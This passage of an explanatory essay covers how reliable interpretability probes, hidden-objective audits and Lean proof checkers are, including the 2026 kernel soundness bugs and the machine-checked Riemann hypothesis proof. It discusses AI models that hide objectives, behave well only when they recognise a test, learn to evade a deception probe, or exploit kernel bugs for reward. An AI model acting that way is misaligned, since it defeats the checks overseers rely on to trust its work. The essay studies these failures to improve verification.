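Researchers have measured error rates for some interpretability tools. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained probes on simple examples of honesty and deception and tested them on more realistic cases, such as a model that conceals insider trading. With the threshold set so that 1 percent of ordinary chats raised a false alarm, the probes caught 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive answers. In use, most alarms would still be false if deception is rare. For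 example, if one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, a probe checking a million answers would catch at least 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

Audits are harder to score because the scorer has to know what there was to find. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, also in 2025, trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded. The fourth could only chat with the model and had no access to its weights or training data. Four teams are too few to give a detection rate, and the successful teams could also search the training data, so their success can't be credited to interpretability alone.

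Even a fairly good audit leaves considerable doubt when it finds nothing. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that an audit would find one 75 percent of the time and would never raise a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance is still 2.7 percent. In the earlier calculation of how much a "yes" should raise confidence, this audit's rate of accepting false claims would be 25 percent.

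The true rate could also be worse than the tests indicate. Researchers train a probe on examples that people thought of, and a model might represent an unfamiliar kind of deception differently. The objectives in audit experiments are ones that researchers planted, which may be easier to find than those that arise by accident. If a developer trains a model until the probe stops responding, the model may learn to avoid the probe rather than to be honest. No current explanation of a large model is close to complete. Gross and colleagues understood the mechanism of a one-layer network very well, but the useful proofs that took the least computation to check still couldn't rule out errors on about 30 percent of inputs. The unexplained part of a large language model is far larger, and could contain a behaviour that nobody has looked for.

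These objections are convincing against any claim that interpretability has ruled out hidden behaviour, but less convincing as a reason to do without it, because the alternatives also miss problems. Angell and colleagues' experiment shows how a model can look safe in a normal test and later fail on most of the same requests. A model that recognises behavioural tests and behaves well in them would pass any number of them, while a probe might still respond to what is happening inside it. If a second check also missed 25 percent of hidden objectives, and its misses were independent of the audit's, two clean results would lower the engineer's estimate from 10 percent to 0.7 percent. If it missed exactly the same objectives as the audit, her estimate would stay at 2.7 percent. The value of interpretability here depends on how different its mistakes are from those of ordinary testing, and nobody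 has measured that well.

An audit that finds signs of a hidden objective is more useful than one that finds nothing, because the auditor can test what she found. She can look for prompts that bring the behaviour out, or alter the suspicious activations and see whether the behaviour changes. Such a finding is somewhat like a verifier's counterexample, while a clean audit is more like a verifier's "yes" without a certificate that others can check.

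## How proof checkers fail and how they are made more reliable

With a certificate, people need to trust only the program that checks a proof, not the program that found it. Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq (formerly called Coq) apply this idea to mathematics in general. People or programs write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language, and a component called the kernel accepts or rejects each proof. The theorem can be about prime numbers, cryptographic software or a neural network.

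### Why the author of a proof doesn't matter

Finding the factors of 8,051 by hand takes some effort, but confirming that 83 × 97 equals 8,051 takes almost none. The check is equally reliable whether the factors came from a mathematician, a lucky guess or someone trying to deceive. A proof checker's kernel works on the same principle. It checks that each step of a formal proof follows from earlier steps by one of a fixed set of rules. The search for the proof can use any method, including a language model that often makes mistakes. If the search doesn't find a proof, the result is inconclusive. A bad search can't make the kernel accept an invalid proof unless the kernel itself is faulty.

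Companies already rely on the Lean kernel to check proofs written by AI. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, May 2026) describes using automatic tools to translate cryptographic code from Rust into Lean, then having two AI provers, Aristotle and Aleph, write the proofs. It concludes that "AI output cannot compromise soundness" because the Lean kernel checks every proof. By the end of August 2026, Lean's developers had repaired eight faults that could have let a false proof through.

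### What a proof of False does

People who test kernels usually look for a proof of a proposition called False, which by definition has no valid proof. A kernel that accepts one such proof can be made to accept a proof of any statement, because every statement follows from a contradiction. Suppose a kernel has accepted both A and "not A". Then "A or B" follows from A, for any B. Since "not A" rules out A, B must be true. B could be the Riemann hypothesis, its negation, or the claim that a certain aircraft never collides with another.

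Once someone has a proof of False, the kernel's acceptance of a proof therefore doesn't by itself show that the theorem is true. Earlier theorems don't become false, and proofs that didn't use the fault will pass again after the developers repair the kernel. How much harm the fault does in the meantime depends on who submits proofs. A mathematician who makes honest mistakes is very unlikely to find an obscure contradiction in the kernel by accident and base a theorem on it. But someone who knows the fault can get any claim accepted, and so can a program that tries millions of variations until one passes.

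### The bugs of 2026

In March 2026, Stérin had Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, search several proof checkers for proofs of False. With tips from experts and about 72 hours of computing, the model found seven in Rocq. It found none in Lean's official kernel, but found two in nanoda, an independent Lean kernel written in Rust, and one in lean4lean, a Lean kernel written in Lean itself. The tips for Rocq and Lean were not equally good, so these counts don't show which system has more bugs. Soon afterwards, a proof of False was also found in Lean's official kernel.

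On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers released a fix for a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, exploiting the bug required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program could already cheat in cruder ways.

A more serious case followed on 25 July, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that you always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean's official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted the disproof. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported it as bug #14576. The developers had a repair ready within an hour.

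The fault was in how Lean's kernel handled nested types, whose definitions refer to themselves inside another type. For example, a tree can be defined as a node that holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel translates such a definition into a simpler auxiliary one and checks that instead. The translation dropped any part of the original that played no role in the data, so the kernel never checked that part. Lean's ordinary front end does check it, so only programs that send definitions straight to the kernel could trigger the fault.

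Nanoda checked the part that the official kernel missed, but its week-old version had an unrelated bug, a missing check on expressions that extract one component from a record. In Kumar's proof, the part that the official kernel missed contained an expression that this version of nanoda wrongly accepted. According to the developers' postmortem, excerpted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the public report of the nanoda bug.

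The developers then searched the kernel for similar problems. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* lists three further soundness bugs, one of which could have let an invalid proof pass even the checking procedure that Lean recommends for untrusted proofs, unless the user also ran an independent kernel. Repairs for three more bugs followed on 21 August, all reported by Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who used the company's internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* describes them as three ways to prove False, two in the kernel and one in the runtime, the supporting software that manages memory for Lean programs.

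One of these faults was in how the kernel reused the results of earlier equality tests. The kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal never accepts unequal expressions, but it sometimes fails to recognise equal ones. If the kernel had already found that a equals b and b equals c, it used those stored results to conclude that a equals c, even where testing a against c directly would have failed. Either result is harmless alone, but the outcome now depended on the order in which the tests were run. A crafted input exploited this to make the kernel generate a definition whose parts didn't match.

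In another failure, the kernel skipped a guard. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so it must not let anyone extract data from a proof. If one proof that "some number has this property" uses 3 and another uses 5, extracting the number from each would give 3 = 5. The kernel applies the guard only if a test identifies something as a proposition. When the test was inconclusive, it returned "no" instead of rejecting the input, so the guard didn't apply.

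The runtime fault was an error in memory management, not in logic. Lean keeps a 32-bit count of how many parts of a program still use each object in memory. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an input could push this count past its limit, and the runtime would then release memory that the kernel was still using.

The following table shows how the different kernels dealt with the Collatz fault and the three from OpenAI:

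| Fault | Official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked part of a nested type | accepted the false proof | rejected it, except in an old version with its own bug | affected |
| Equality answers that depended on order | accepted | rejected | not reported |
| Skipped guard on extracting data | accepted | accepted | believed unaffected |
| Overflowing memory counter | accepted | unaffected | not reported |

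In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Lean developer Joachim Breitner describes the summer as "a short spike" of bugs and attributes it to AI models that had become very good at finding them. The spike could mean that the models have now found most of the bugs, or that better models will find more. Breitner also says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless somebody asked it to. That is somewhat reassuring, but if a developer trains a prover by rewarding every proof that the kernel accepts, an exploit earns the same reward as a real proof and may be easier to find.

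Lean also makes some of this trouble more likely by giving its kernel a lot to do. *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a Machine Logic blog post about the false Collatz disproof, makes this criticism but acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. Breitner thinks critics have exaggerated the worry about nested types. He has always found the theory behind them plausible, but the code needs intricate bookkeeping, where programmers are likely to make mistakes.

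As part of the repairs, the developers added some extra checks as a precaution. The kernel now checks the rules it generates from a definition, which it previously assumed were correct. It also no longer computes whole numbers that take up more than 128 megabytes, because a short malicious proof could otherwise make it produce enormous ones. A legitimate proof that needs such numbers will fail until the user raises the limit.

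### How to check a proof you don't trust

A Lean file is a program. The commands that build a proof, called tactics, run as soon as Lean processes the file, and they can do anything a program can do. Someone who downloads a proof and compiles it therefore runs a stranger's code before the kernel has checked the theorem. That code might add a theorem without the kernel checking it, or change how Lean interprets the statement that the reader sees.

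Lean's manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* then sets out four checks of increasing strength:

| Check | What it adds | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Blue check marks in the editor | The kernel accepted a proof of this theorem | An imported theorem may be unfinished |
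| List of axioms | Reveals gaps and added assumptions anywhere in the proof | A library may have bypassed the kernel |
| lean4checker | Runs the stored proofs through the kernel again | An attacker may have corrupted the stored files or the computer |
| comparator with an independent kernel | Isolates the untrusted code and compares the statement with a trusted copy | All the kernels used may share a bug |

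Comparator starts from a short file, the challenge, in which someone the user trusts has written the theorem without a proof. It compiles the untrusted proof in a sandbox, which isolates the proof's code from the rest of the machine. Then it exports the finished proof as plain data. Outside the sandbox, one or more kernels check this data, and comparator confirms that the theorem proved is the one in the challenge. Hulin's bug did not affect comparator because no foreign code is left to run by this stage. The Collatz bug did affect it, because the content of the proof triggered the fault and the export preserves that content.

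Authors can set up this check for their readers. For example, a library on a geometric problem of Erdős in Lean's package index, Reservoir, comes with a separate challenge file that imports only Mathlib, the shared library of formal mathematics. Readers need to read only that file to see what the Erdős library proves.

### An extra axiom that brings in the compiler

One command prints the list of axioms that a Lean proof depends on, and the list is easy to read. An ordinary proof depends on at most three standard axioms, propext, Classical.choice and Quot.sound. If the author left a gap in the proof, an axiom named sorryAx appears in the list. Any other axiom in the list is an additional assumption that the reader has to judge.

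The most common legitimate reason for an extra axiom is speed. The kernel carries out calculations slowly, step by step. Lean's native_decide tactic instead compiles the calculation into machine code, runs it and records the answer as an axiom. Someone checking a neural network certificate with a million pieces might want this speed, but using the tactic adds the compiler to the trusted computing base, along with every library function whose fast compiled version differs from its logical definition. Independent kernels can't check these steps because they have no access to Lean's compiler.

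The security company Trail of Bits found a mismatch between a function's logical definition and its compiled code while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new code review tool. *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes the function, which extracts a piece of a text. For positions far beyond the end of the text, the logical definition gave an empty piece, while the compiled code returned the whole text. The kernel could therefore prove that the piece was empty, and native_decide could "prove" that it wasn't. The company used this contradiction to derive Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, and the editor showed its blue check marks next to the proof.

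The kernel worked correctly, drawing valid conclusions from a false axiom it had been given. Anyone who printed the list of axioms would have seen a fourth entry that named native_decide. Since version 4.29, Lean has added a separate axiom for each such calculation instead of a single general one, so a reader can also see how many calculations in a proof must be trusted.

### How independent the independent kernels are

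The standard argument for using several kernels, given in the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, is that a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another. The record of 2026 only partly supports this. Nanoda's author wrote it separately and in a different language, yet it accepted the same false proof as the official kernel when the guard on extracting data failed. Lean4lean had the Collatz bug because its author had carried over that part of the official code. Two neural network verifiers likewise failed together because both used the same faulty library.

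Even if the kernels' bugs are unrelated, multiplying the small chances that each kernel would miss a false proof doesn't give the chance that an attacker gets one past all of them. The multiplication assumes that false proofs reach each kernel at random, whereas an attacker looks for one that every kernel will accept. Kumar's disproof showed that a single proof can exploit two unrelated bugs.

Still, an up-to-date nanoda would have stopped three of the four faults in the table, and lean4lean seems not to have had the fourth. An attacker who has to get past both checkers needs more bugs and has less time to use them before someone repairs one. Users only get this benefit if they keep every kernel current, as The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* urged after the Collatz episode. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection of Lean checkers, held 36 by December. The developers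 are also simplifying Lean's logic so that a new checker takes less work to write.

### Checkers with their own correctness proofs

Checking a proof with more kernels makes a false acceptance less likely but can't rule it out. Breitner argues that the real fix is a verified checker, one with a mathematical proof that it never accepts a false theorem. Such a proof would exclude programming mistakes in the checking algorithm. It would also settle whether Lean's logic contains a contradiction, which adding kernels could not reveal if they all implement that logic faithfully.

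Mario Carneiro has worked for years on lean4lean, a Lean kernel that he aims to prove correct. When the bugs of summer 2026 appeared, he had not finished the theory that the proof depends on. In December, Breitner mentioned rumours that an AI had finished it, but nobody had published the result. Lean4lean was therefore useful as another independent kernel, but it did not yet come with a complete correctness proof.

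Breitner didn't want to wait, so at the end of July he tried something less ambitious with Claude's help. He set out to build what he calls a verifying checker, which justifies its work each time it checks a proof, whereas a verified checker comes with one proof that covers everything it will ever accept. He modified nanoda so that it translated each expression into set theory and proved every step there. For example, when it replaced one expression with another, it also had to prove that both stood for the same set. In effect, the checker would produce a certificate for its own verdict. A bug elsewhere in the checker could then stop it from finishing, but couldn't lead to a false acceptance as long as the small set theory component was correct.

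The modified checker handled a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow for regular use, because it had to build and carry around long statements about sets. To get facts for its proofs, it also had to repeat many type checks that the ordinary method can skip. Breitner abandoned it after a few weeks but kept one piece, a tool called lean-inductive-models. The tool rebuilds complicated type definitions, including nested ones, from five basic types and proves that the rebuilt versions behave as they should. A checker that uses it no longer needs the intricate code that contained the Collatz bug. The tool also catches both attacks that an OpenAI agent produced from the fault in the kernel's memory of equalities.

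By November, Breitner had created con-leche, a checker with a correctness proof. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), formal proofs show, relative to set theory, that neither con-leche nor a related checker called con-ron can accept a false proof.

### Seventeen million lines about the Riemann hypothesis

These defences had their largest public test almost at once. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that the points where the zeta function equals zero all have real part ½, apart from the known ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Alpöge published a four-page note and a Lean library of about 17 million lines. He said that he was presenting the argument before he had mastered the mathematics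 around it. Mint (2026) reports that his work with AI produced more than 250,000 pages.

Nobody could read the proof in a reasonable time, so for the moment everything depended on the checking. On the day of the announcement, Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of his checks, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). He first compiled all 175,187 modules of the library without errors, using the August version of Lean that contained the repairs for OpenAI's three faults. That version still had the text-cutting bug, but the library's five main theorems depended only on the three standard axioms, so no step of their proofs used native_decide.

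He also compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies, and they matched byte for byte. This guards against a dishonest author who supplies a copy of Mathlib with its definition of "Riemann hypothesis" changed to something trivial.

The exported proof was 61.6 gigabytes. Nanoda accepted it after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche after just over three minutes on 64. A second con-leche run compared the five theorems with a challenge file that imports only Mathlib, and confirmed that the library proves those statements. Lean4lean checked the compiled modules one at a time. It exceeded its step limit on five modules, which all passed when Sutherland raised the limit.

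The log also contains an inconclusive result that could be mistaken for a rejection. Lean's latest version came with slightly older copies of con-leche and con-ron, and neither could check the proof because they didn't support one of the types in it. A newer con-leche supported the type and accepted the proof. Verified checkers may often be unable to check some proofs at first, since a correctness proof shows that a checker is sound, not that it is complete.

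Lean's official kernel took the longest because it runs on a single thread. Sutherland's run on the full export had not finished by 22 November, according to the Russian news report *Гипотеза Римана* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities had declared "full confidence" in the proof the day before, in a statement that lists the official kernel among the checkers that had examined the export. The statement may refer to someone else's run. According to Sutherland's log, the official kernel had accepted every module in compiled form, which is a somewhat weaker check because it assumes the compiled files are well formed.

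Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a programming tool built on the same family of models that helped to find the proof. Others don't have to take his word for the results, which makes this less worrying. He published the exported files, with digital fingerprints that reveal any change, and the commands to repeat the checks. Dozens of other people also compiled the library and reported the same export.

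The theorem could have been wrongly accepted only if the official kernel, nanoda, lean4lean and con-leche had all accepted the same invalid proof, even though con-leche has a correctness proof. No bug found in 2026 came close to causing such a failure.

### What a verified checker still assumes

A proof that a checker is correct also depends on assumptions. The proof for con-leche relies on set theory, and some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Gödel showed that a consistent system of rules that includes ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so a proof that Lean's logic never leads to False has to use something outside that logic. Set theory is a reasonable choice because most mathematicians already rely on it, and a contradiction in it would affect far more than the safety of one verified system.

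A more practical concern is that the correctness proof covers the checker's logical definition, not the program that runs. Users build con-leche with Lean's own compiler, and it runs on Lean's runtime. The bug that Trail of Bits found was a disagreement between a function's logical definition and its compiled code. If a verified checker relied on such a function, its correctness proof might not hold for the compiled program. The overflowing memory counter was a fault in the same runtime. The portable Linux releases of Lean had also used version 6.1.2 of GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic with very large numbers. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* warns that GMP versions before 6.3.0 have bugs that can make Lean produce wrong results in rare cases.

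Unverified independent kernels are therefore still useful alongside a verified one. Nanoda has no correctness proof, but it doesn't depend on Lean's compiler or runtime. If a memory fault made con-leche accept a false proof, nanoda would accept the same proof only if it had a bug of its own. Con-leche's correctness proof, in turn, guards against mistakes in the logic that nanoda's author might have repeated from the official kernel.

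Another program also had to check the correctness proof, and that program could have had a bug. The risk seems small, because the bug would have had to affect a proof that nobody wrote to exploit it. But if an AI writes the correctness proof, it needs the same precautions as any other untrusted proof. Users also need to run the version and mode that the proof covers. In Sutherland's log, con-leche accepted the export in its "verified" mode. The processor and memory also have to work, and comparator's sandbox has to keep the untrusted code away from the tools that check it.

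No checker can verify that the challenge file states the right theorem. For the Riemann hypothesis, that file relies on a short definition that specialists in Lean and number theory had examined long before. The statement about Klaus and colleagues' cryptographic code includes the translation tools' Lean version of the whole program. If the translation is wrong, every kernel will still accept a valid proof, but the proof will be about a different program from the one people run.

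## When the specification or the model of the world is wrong

A correct proof may not establish what people care about, such as whether two aircraft will collide. Better proof checkers don't help, because the formal claim is true and they should accept it.

The mismatch can arise in four ways:

- The specification omits something that matters.
- The formal statement or argument differs from the one people think has a proof.
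- The premises can never all hold, so the guarantee covers no situation at all.
- The model of the surroundings is false.

### What the specification omits

By April 2026, ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib in the proof assistant Lean, and proved theorems about it. In a June presentation, the Lean project (2026) summarised the result by saying that an AI had "proved the code correct".

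One of the main theorems guarantees that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. (The version in the June presentation lets the user set the size limit.) This property is useful, but two functions that return their input unchanged also have it. The theorem alone doesn't require the library to make data smaller or to produce files that other programs can read, though other proofs and a test suite cover some of these points. The theorem also applies only to data that the library itself compressed, so it doesn't cover the data an attacker would send.

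The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how its author had Claude attack a verified library over a weekend. He first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't give up on code it knew to be verified. The main method was fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of unusual or malformed inputs. About 105 million runs turned up no memory corruption in the library's own code, but Claude found two bugs outside what the proofs cover. One was in the part of the library that reads archive files, which nobody had proved anything about. It used the size stated in the file without checking it, so a small archive with an enormous stated size could make the program run out of memory and crash. The other was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, which every Lean program relies on.

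The post compares this with a 2011 study of CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof. That study found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisation stages. In both cases the proofs seem to have worked for the code they covered. "Proved the code correct" was too broad a description of lean-zip, because it suggests that the proofs covered the whole program.

Fonseca and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2017, when they examined three formally verified distributed systems, which run on several computers at once and have to keep their data consistent. Of the 16 bugs they found, 11 were in the code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk or the users, three were in specifications, and two were in verification tools. *Specifying Paxos for System Builders* (2026) points out that none were in the protocols as their designers had originally described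 them. One of the specification bugs was a missing requirement that the system carry out each request exactly once, so a system that made the same payment twice could have satisfied the specification.

Engineers can add a missing requirement once somebody notices it. Omissions are harder to fix when the requirement uses a vague word. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that any specification of an ambiguous concept such as "harm" is necessarily incomplete. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to read the network's beliefs.

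Developers can replace "harm" with something easier to measure, but this is riskier with a capable AI. A measure that tracks harm well in ordinary situations may stop doing so once a system searches for the best action the specification permits, because the search can find cases the measure misses, even if they would almost never come up by chance.

### A correct proof of something else

In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof that smooth solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. Another AI model then spent 17 hours writing a version of the proof in Lean, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the 166-page paper was technically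 correct but found it very difficult to read. The Lean version was therefore an important reason to trust the result.

In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean proof isn't the proof in the paper. For example, one lemma in the paper limits how sharply the solution of an auxiliary equation can vary, given limits on how sharply its input varies. To control m derivatives of the solution, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5 and is therefore weaker. The paper and the Lean code also contain different estimates of a pressure term, reached by different arguments.

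Bastounis and colleagues use a much simpler example to show how this can happen. Take this claim:

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1

The claim is true, but they gave ChatGPT a wrong proof of it, based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this product equals −1, while the original expression equals 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT found the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the "translation" might conclude that the original argument was correct. An AI that keeps revising its Lean code until the kernel accepts it has no reason to preserve the original argument, and has to replace it if it is wrong.

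They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they don't claim that the paper's proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes the problem as unlikely to be fatal and reports OpenAI's reply that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. That is plausible, but the objection remains because the kernel would have checked only one of the two proofs, and anyone who uses the paper's stronger lemma elsewhere would be relying on an argument that no machine has verified.

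The same thing could happen in a safety case. A regulator might approve a system after reading an English explanation, while the kernel checked a different argument. The conclusion would still hold if the final formal statement were right. But the regulator might also have relied on an unproved step in the explanation, such as the claim that one sensor is enough in fog.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing. The meaning of a text can depend on whether some object is well defined, which can in turn depend on a question that no program can settle. In their classification, the general task is harder than the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. This rules out a perfect automatic translator, but an expert can still check one short specification, just as verifiers can still settle many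 individual claims about neural networks despite the worst-case results.

### Guarantees that cover nothing

A statement with an impossible premise is always true. For example:

> **Premise:** the distance to the intruder is at least 1,500 and at most 549.
> **Conclusion:** the network never reports "clear of conflict".

No number is both at least 1,500 and at most 549, so nothing meets the premise. There can then be no counterexample, and a sound verifier can correctly answer "yes". It could give the same answer for a network that always reports "clear of conflict". Logicians call such a statement vacuously true. An engineer could write this premise by converting only one limit from feet to metres. The head-on property for ACAS Xu covers distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet, and 1,800 feet is about 549 metres.

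The contradiction is obvious here because both numbers are in the same line, but in a large project the conflicting assumptions may be in different files written by different teams. Beer and colleagues at IBM reported in the 1990s that typically about 20 percent of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs on a new hardware design. In their experience, a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the surroundings.

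A premise can also be possible to satisfy but rarely true. If only one emergency in a thousand meets the conditions, the guarantee isn't vacuous, but it doesn't cover the other 999. Readers can't tell from the proof how often its premises hold, so someone has to estimate this from records of actual use.

### A false model of the surroundings

Most of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found involved the environment in which the verified code ran. A proof about a distributed system has to make assumptions about the network and the disk. In one system, the network could deliver the same message twice, which broke the promised consistency. In another, a crash while a server was saving its state could lose data. The proofs remained valid for environments where neither event occurs.

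Networks and disks are relatively easy to describe, because people designed them and wrote manuals for them. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the surroundings that matter most for AI risk are far harder to describe. Physics, chemistry and biology are far from having a complete set of rules for deducing what a system will do to the world. Even with such rules, a proof would need accurate data about the starting conditions, such as the state of the body that a new virus infects.

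To show how far we are from simulating an infection in a human body, Dickson points to a 2022 simulation that covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell with two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and an infection can take years to run its course. Predicting the effects of misinformation would also require a model of the people who read it.

Dickson contrasts these hopes with what formal methods achieve today. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a verification tool to rule out certain faults in the lander's software, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about a fifth of that risk. On those figures, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate only from about 50 to about 40 percent.

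Steve Omohundro, who set out a plan for provably safe systems with the physicist Max Tegmark in 2023, agreed with many of these points but drew a different conclusion. He replied that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design systems whose safety can be proved. For instance, the halting problem is no obstacle to a programmer who writes only programs that obviously stop. Omohundro concedes that industry rarely uses formal methods and that this is some evidence they are difficult to use, but he expects AI to make proofs much easier to produce. His main concern is infrastructure that resists attacks by AI, such as software without security holes and hardware that doesn't leak cryptographic keys.

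He also argues that physicists already know the laws behind everything in ordinary human experience. That may be true, but it doesn't give engineers a usable model. Engineers use approximations that suit a particular purpose, often fitted to experiments, rather than deriving the behaviour of a bridge or a cell from particle physics. A proof based on such an approximation is only as reliable as the approximation.

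### Models that admit their uncertainty

Dalrymple and colleagues take a position between these two. They rank world models from level 0, where assumptions are only implicit in the training data, to level 5, where the specification has to hold in every possible world and no model is needed. Level 3 models are models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited. Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound simplification of physical law. One system can combine levels, for example by using a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it.

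The model should also include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee is weaker where knowledge is poor. For human behaviour, one proposal is to model a set of possible behaviours instead of a single prediction, and to require the verifier to prove safety for every behaviour in the set. Choosing the set is difficult. If the set used to verify a car includes everything other drivers could physically do, some driver can always cause a crash, so no car will pass. If it includes only what sensible drivers do, the guarantee doesn't cover reckless ones.

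Some proponents of formal verification reject the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would show that the world is predictable enough. This argument is weak because a dangerous AI needs only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover everything the system might do. And if the accurate model exists only in the AI's weights, a verifier may not be able to use it.

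They also point out that every approach to AI safety depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes these beliefs explicit. This is a better argument, because when the assumptions are in writing, other people can dispute them and engineers can monitor some of them. But the list may still be incomplete, and a guarantee that honestly states its uncertainty may be too weak to be useful.

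### A test case: orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order want to avoid producing anything dangerous. This task comes up on all sides of the dispute, and the answer depends on which specification one tries to prove:

| Specification | What the model has to describe | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| The machine never makes a sequence that matches a fixed list | The machine and the list | Whether the list is complete |
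| The machine makes only sequences that meet a cautious standard of evidence, or that an expert has approved | The machine, the evidence and the approval process | Whether the standard and the experts are right |
| The machine never makes anything that could harm people | Biology, medicine and how people will use the product | Nearly everything, since no adequate model exists |

Omohundro's approach works well for the fixed list of sequences. A program can compare sequences exactly, and engineers can design a machine that won't start without the comparison. Dalrymple and colleagues list building a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens as a task that doesn't require complex specifications or world models. The guarantee still depends on physical assumptions, such as that the machine makes the sequence it has checked and that nobody has tampered with the machine.

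Dickson's objection is convincing against the broadest specification. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a more ambitious screening system that would verify that the risk of harmful applications stays below a conservative bound. Its world model would have to relate molecular structure to disease. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds compares this requirement to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology" and notes that the role of much of the RNA in the human body is unknown.

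The cautious standard is closest to what Dalrymple and colleagues mean by a conservative model. Under this standard, the system treats an unfamiliar sequence as an inconclusive result and sends it to an expert, so the system doesn't have to predict what the sequence would do. This adds work and delay. If a company gets a million orders a year, almost all of them harmless, and the system can clear 95 percent of the harmless ones, experts have to examine about 50,000 orders a year. Proving that the system meets the standard also doesn't make the standard itself more likely to be right. If there is a 1 percent chance that the standard is badly wrong, that chance stays at 1 percent however carefully engineers verify the system.

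Much of the disagreement is therefore about which specification should count as safety. Omohundro and Dickson can both be right, because Omohundro mostly has in mind proofs that nobody can hijack a machine, while Dickson mostly has in mind proofs that the machine can't contribute to harm anywhere. The first kind of proof requires a model of the machine and its attackers, and the second requires a description of every way harm can occur.

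The history of bridges gives some support to the middle position. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theoretical understanding later reduced failures to less than 0.4 percent per decade. Engineers did this with approximate models, not with proofs from the laws of physics. But an AI system, unlike most bridges, may face an opponent who searches for its weakest point, and a small error in the model of the world then matters much more.

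In 2024 the UK's publicly funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency began backing the idea through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, directed by Dalrymple. Under the plan, AI would help experts write world models and specifications, then produce solutions with proofs that people could check. The programme chose applications in particular industries, such as energy, which is a more realistic target than proving that an AI system can never cause harm.

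### How often the statement is wrong

Measurements from 2025 suggest that writing the right formal statement is difficult for both people and AI. Ospanov and colleagues reviewed miniF2F, a set of competition problems written in both English and Lean, and found discrepancies between the two versions in more than half of the problems. Many researchers had used the set for years to measure how well AI proves theorems, and Lean could not detect the discrepancies.

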